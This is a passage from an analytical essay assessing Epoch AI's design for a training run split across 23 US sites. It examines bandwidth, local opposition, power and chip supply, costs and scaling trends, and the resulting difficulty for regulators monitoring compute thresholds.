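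However, Microsoft's network is much slower than the one in the report's design. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, put its maximum speed at 400 terabits per second, one-fifteenth of the design's 6,000. At that speed, sending the gradient of the report's 72-trillion-parameter model would take 2.9 seconds per update, which would lengthen training by about 60% if communication did not overlap with computation. Microsoft can manage with less bandwidth because it trains smaller models, and it could also use low-communication methods.

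Meta has built links with three to eight times the capacity the report calls for, carrying 16 to 48 Pbps between each pair of regions in its large clusters (Meta, *Building Prometheus*, 2026). These links probably cover shorter distances than those in the report. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe separate regional backbones that Meta built for "even longer distances". They also introduce a switch with twice the capacity of the one in the report's budget, so a developer would now need half as many switches.

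Equipment makers expect more of this. In June 2026 Marvell set out plans for optical links between data centers thousands of kilometers apart, with samples due later that year (Shilov, 2026, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*). By November Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networks between regions for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this work to limits on power and cooling. Companies that sell network equipment want this market to exist, but they would be unlikely to develop the products without interest from large customers.

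Sources disagree about how common such training is. Mehboob and Zink describe it as an emerging standard practice for large workloads. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that clusters of several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below the scale of the largest systems. Epoch AI's description seems closer to the public evidence, because a company can connect two sites and still use them mainly for separate jobs. Premise 4 of the report's argument has some support, because companies are already paying for the option to split a run, before a shortage of large sites forces them to.

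### Local opposition

Opposition from residents could push developers toward or away from splitting their sites. Some local governments in the United States have temporarily banned new data centers, and Epoch AI lists political resistance among the things that could delay the sites it tracks. One dispute can stop the whole project if a developer has a single campus, while a developer with a network of sites can drop a hostile county and look for another near the fiber route.

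But the network also needs many more approvals. If each proposed site has an 80% chance of approval, independently of the others, the chance that all 23 succeed is about 0.6%. If the developer applies for 30 sites and needs any 23, the chance rises to 76%, close to the 80% for a single campus. So a network can be about as likely to win approval as a campus, but only if the developer prepares about seven extra sites and takes part in 30 local disputes instead of one.

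Statewide bans would weaken this protection, because the sites' outcomes would no longer be independent. Six of the report's plants, totaling 2.4 GW, are in Illinois. Neighbors would also regard the sites as large. The smallest would have about 227 megawatts of computing equipment, nearly as much as the 237 megawatts at Google's Papillion site in Nebraska, which held the world record in August 2024. So splitting probably helps against scattered local bans, but it would do little against statewide opposition.

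## What the report implies for AI scaling to 2030, and how it was received

The size of the training run that a developer could support with several gigawatts from scattered sites depends on how good the chips are and how long the run lasts. In the 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single campus of 1 to 5 GW could support a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and a network of 2 to 45 GW could support 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. These are 80% confidence intervals. The compute ranges are wider than the power ranges because Epoch AI also allowed for runs of two to nine months and was unsure how fast chips would improve.

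The central estimate for a network was 8 GW. US data centers of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would become 90 GW by 2030 if it grew by 15% a year. Data centers that don't serve AI would grow by 8% a year, from 37 GW to 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

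The 30 GW figure is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, the same calculation would give about 3 GW for the largest run, and at 20% about 16 GW.

AI power capacity so far appears to be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute with Epoch AI, put US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and projected that it could exceed 50 GW by 2030. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, projects 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. If total capacity were 50 GW, the largest training run would get 13 GW under the 2024 report's shares.

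But the 80% share now looks too high. Ostrovsky reports that OpenAI's final training runs use less than a quarter of its research computing, and that much of the rest goes to experiments and models it never releases. At that ratio, a company that kept its experiments going during a 10 GW run would need at least 40 GW for research alone. It could pause the experiments for 100 days, but that would be a serious setback in a fast-moving field.

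### Why the two reports disagree

The 2024 report estimates 2 × 10^29 FLOP from 6 GW, while Sevilla and Troynikov estimate only 5 × 10^28 FLOP from 10 GW. Before rounding, the two estimates of compute per gigawatt differ sevenfold.

Epoch AI calculated the 2024 figure by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP uses about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI assumed that chips would do four times as much work per watt by 2030, that 8-bit arithmetic would double this, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

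The newer report also uses 8-bit arithmetic, so the difference comes from three other assumptions:

| | 2024 report | 23-site design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 216 days | 100 days | 2.16 |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt | 4.7 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 2.56 |
| Utilization | 38% | 30% | 1.27 |
| Compute per gigawatt | 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 7.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, longer runs explain about 40% of the gap, better hardware nearly half, and utilization the rest. The 2024 calculation assumes the 38% utilization rate implied by Llama's training. The effect of run length also appears in a note in the 2024 report, which estimates that 5 GW would give about 7 × 10^28 FLOP if the run lasted only 100 days.

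The assumption about hardware efficiency is holding up. Based on the plans for Meta's Hyperion campus, its chips should do about 1.7 times as much computation per watt at the start of 2028 as the racks in the 23-site design. Two more years of improvement at the historical rate of 28% a year would raise this to 2.8 times, slightly more than the 2024 report assumes.

Longer runs are less certain because developers choose the length. EPRI cites an estimate that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, since a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. Competition probably makes the practical limit shorter. EPRI assumes runs will lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, and calculates that at 15% they would reach 200 days by 2030.

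### When the trend reaches the report's run

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after training it with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The report's run is 100 times larger. Training compute would grow that much in 3.3 years at fourfold annual growth, or 2.9 years at fivefold, so a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be on trend between May and November 2028.

It would probably not need 10 GW by then. EPRI's central forecast is that the power of the largest run will grow 2.6-fold a year from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, reaching 2 to 4 GW in the months in question and 10 GW only in late 2029. At that point, compute growing 4.2-fold a year would have passed 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the figure in the 2024 report.

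Because Sevilla and Troynikov assume 2025 chips, they combine the compute expected for 2028 with the power expected for the end of 2029. This overstates the power problem for their run and understates the network problem for a real 10 GW run, which would be about four times as large.

Suppose such a run used twice as large a model and twice as much text as the report's design. The gradient would double to 2.3 petabits. The critical batch size would grow by a factor of only 1.38, so the cluster would have to complete an update every 3.4 seconds to finish in 100 days. Keeping the exchange to 5% of that time would require links of about 16 Pbps, three times what the original design needs. A 200-day run would require about 7.4 Pbps. Meta's links between regions already have that much capacity, so the network still looks feasible, at least over shorter distances.

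EPRI's forecast that power will grow faster than in the past also has a weakness. It rests mainly on the expectation that training runs will lengthen more slowly, and EPRI concedes that developers might respond by accepting slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters. EPRI's simpler projection, which assumes power keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, gives just over 4 GW in 2030.

### Would something else slow growth first?

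The 23-site design spreads a training run's power demand across locations but doesn't increase the national supply. If five developers each wanted 10 GW for a run, they would together need about as much power as EPRI expects all US AI data centers to have in 2030, leaving almost nothing for serving users. The claim that power is unlikely to slow scaling therefore depends on whether national supply is sufficient.

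Ostrovsky, making Epoch AI's wider case, thinks US power supply will probably keep up. US generation has been flat for decades, but so has demand, and electricity prices after inflation have hardly changed since the early 2000s. Energy is also cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. The 2024 report estimated that building and running gas plants with carbon capture for a cluster of H100s would have added about 20% to the cost of the chips. By 2030 the figure would be 40%, because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use.

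Time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to the 2024 report, developers can build a gas plant in under two years, but new transformers can take two years, connecting a plant to the grid takes about five, and a new transmission line takes about ten. A company that decides in 2026 to build can expect new gas plants before 2030, but not new long-distance lines. This is a good reason to split a training run across several sites with their own generators, which don't need those lines. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

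Signs of strain have already appeared where the report places most of its sites. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, while some industry observers blamed the grid operator's flawed forecasts. In the report, Sevilla and Troynikov quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. A shortage of power had therefore already slowed at least one company when they wrote, but their claim is about whether it will slow the whole field by much.

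Chips are a less immediate limit. In December 2025 the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the report's cluster would have needed 59% of them. Sevilla and Troynikov assume that computing capacity grows 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would exceed 190 million by the end of 2028, and the cluster would need only 5% of it. But the largest runs are growing faster than the stock of chips. If compute per run grows 4.2-fold and runs get 15% longer each year, the largest run's share of the world's chips grows about 1.6-fold a year. Starting from 5% at the end of 2028, it would reach a third around the end of 2032, which is the share the 2024 report gives the largest company.

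This is only a rough projection. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that chip production would limit the largest training run to between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP, a range that overlaps heavily with its range for power. Its main concerns about chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated.

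Money could run short sooner. The buildings and racks in the report's design would cost about $240 billion, nearly two-thirds of EPRI's $370 billion figure for capital spending by all the large cloud companies in 2025. EPRI estimates that xAI's Memphis cluster cost $7 billion and that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, costs would rise from $7 billion to $240 billion in about four years, so the report's cluster is roughly on trend for 2029. The trend will last that long only if larger models earn enough to pay for it. EPRI concludes that distributed training alone cannot sustain scaling indefinitely, because chip costs keep rising.

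### Work that needs little communication

The report's stress test leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate a model's attempts at a task can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new version.

The startup Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines connected over the internet generated attempts, with about four times the computing power of the machines that updated the model. At the same ratio, only 2 GW of a 10 GW cluster would have to be closely linked, and the other 8 GW could be almost anywhere. A single campus of the size planned for 2028 could supply the 2 GW.

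Synthetic data would have a similar effect. In the 2024 report, Epoch AI estimated that a developer might use about as much compute to generate high-quality training text with an existing model as to train the new one. About half of the compute would then go to work that needs hardly any coordination between sites. The estimate is speculative, and no developer had used the technique at that scale for pretraining at the time.

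Both examples support the conclusion that a shortage of large sites won't slow AI by much. But they also make the 6 Pbps network less necessary. A company might get around the power limit with one large campus for updating the model and many ordinary data centers for everything else.

### Smaller runs than forecasters expected

Anthropic has since given a reason to doubt that developers will want a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP so soon. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents the company's record of how pretraining has improved its models. The post also stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used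 to train Claude, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported.

That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a model from the year before. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since Grok 4, they would have reached 2 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, at least 20 times what most Claude models used.

However, "most" may leave out the largest ones. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that the large run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, growth of four- to fivefold a year from that run would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP between March and July 2029, less than a year later than the trend from Grok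 4. If the largest runs instead used 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, the same growth would reach 5 × 10^28 in late 2030 at the earliest.

Anthropic may also be unusual, since McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he doesn't have their figures. Efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for compute so far. EPRI cites an estimate that each year the compute language models needed for the same performance fell by about two-thirds, while total training compute continued to grow about fourfold. Companies can also use the compute they save for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users. Anthropic's figures are therefore stronger evidence against the need for one enormous synchronized run than against the need for more power.

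### Reception and oversight

Epoch AI has maintained the report's conclusion, which Ostrovsky repeated in July 2026. In a December 2025 follow-up on internet training, Sevilla describes decentralized training as using ten sites of about a gigawatt each, which fits the growth of large campuses better than 23 smaller sites. Outside Epoch AI, Rahman's May 2026 paper builds on the report.

Some of the interest in decentralized training comes from people who work on regulation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, the July 2025 governance paper, had already raised the worry that spreading compute over many places makes it harder for governments to track. This is a weak objection to the report's design. Sevilla argues in the follow-up that large data centers on a dedicated fiber network are still easy to track, since only a few of the biggest companies can afford them. A developer would also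 need permits for 4,800 km of cable. Sevilla and Troynikov also considered networks of more than 1,000 smaller sites, but saw little advantage in them except perhaps that they are easier to hide.

Training over the internet would be harder to regulate because it has no large sites to inspect. Sevilla found that the compute used in the largest internet training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs overall. But the biggest internet project had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. If both trends continued, internet training would take five and a half years to catch up.

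Sevilla doubted that these projects could find enough machines to keep growing so fast. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could manage around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Low-communication methods also waste more compute as the number of machines grows. He concluded that internet training was unlikely to catch up with the largest runs this decade.

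That conclusion is less reassuring given Anthropic's figures. The gap is about 1,000-fold when measured against Grok 4, but about 170-fold when measured against 10^26 FLOP. At 20-fold growth a year, projects that train over the internet would close the smaller gap by late 2027. They would probably still produce a weaker model with the same compute, because they would lack Anthropic's training methods.

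A small private cluster may be a bigger problem for regulators than either kind of decentralized training. With the chips and utilization the report assumes, about 107 racks drawing 21 megawatts could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The smallest of the report's 23 sites would have 14 times as many racks. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which could still be more than 10^26 FLOP.

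Anthropic has responded by recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. It had described 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Splitting a run across sites wouldn't help a developer avoid such a rule, as long as the threshold applies to the whole run rather than to each data center.
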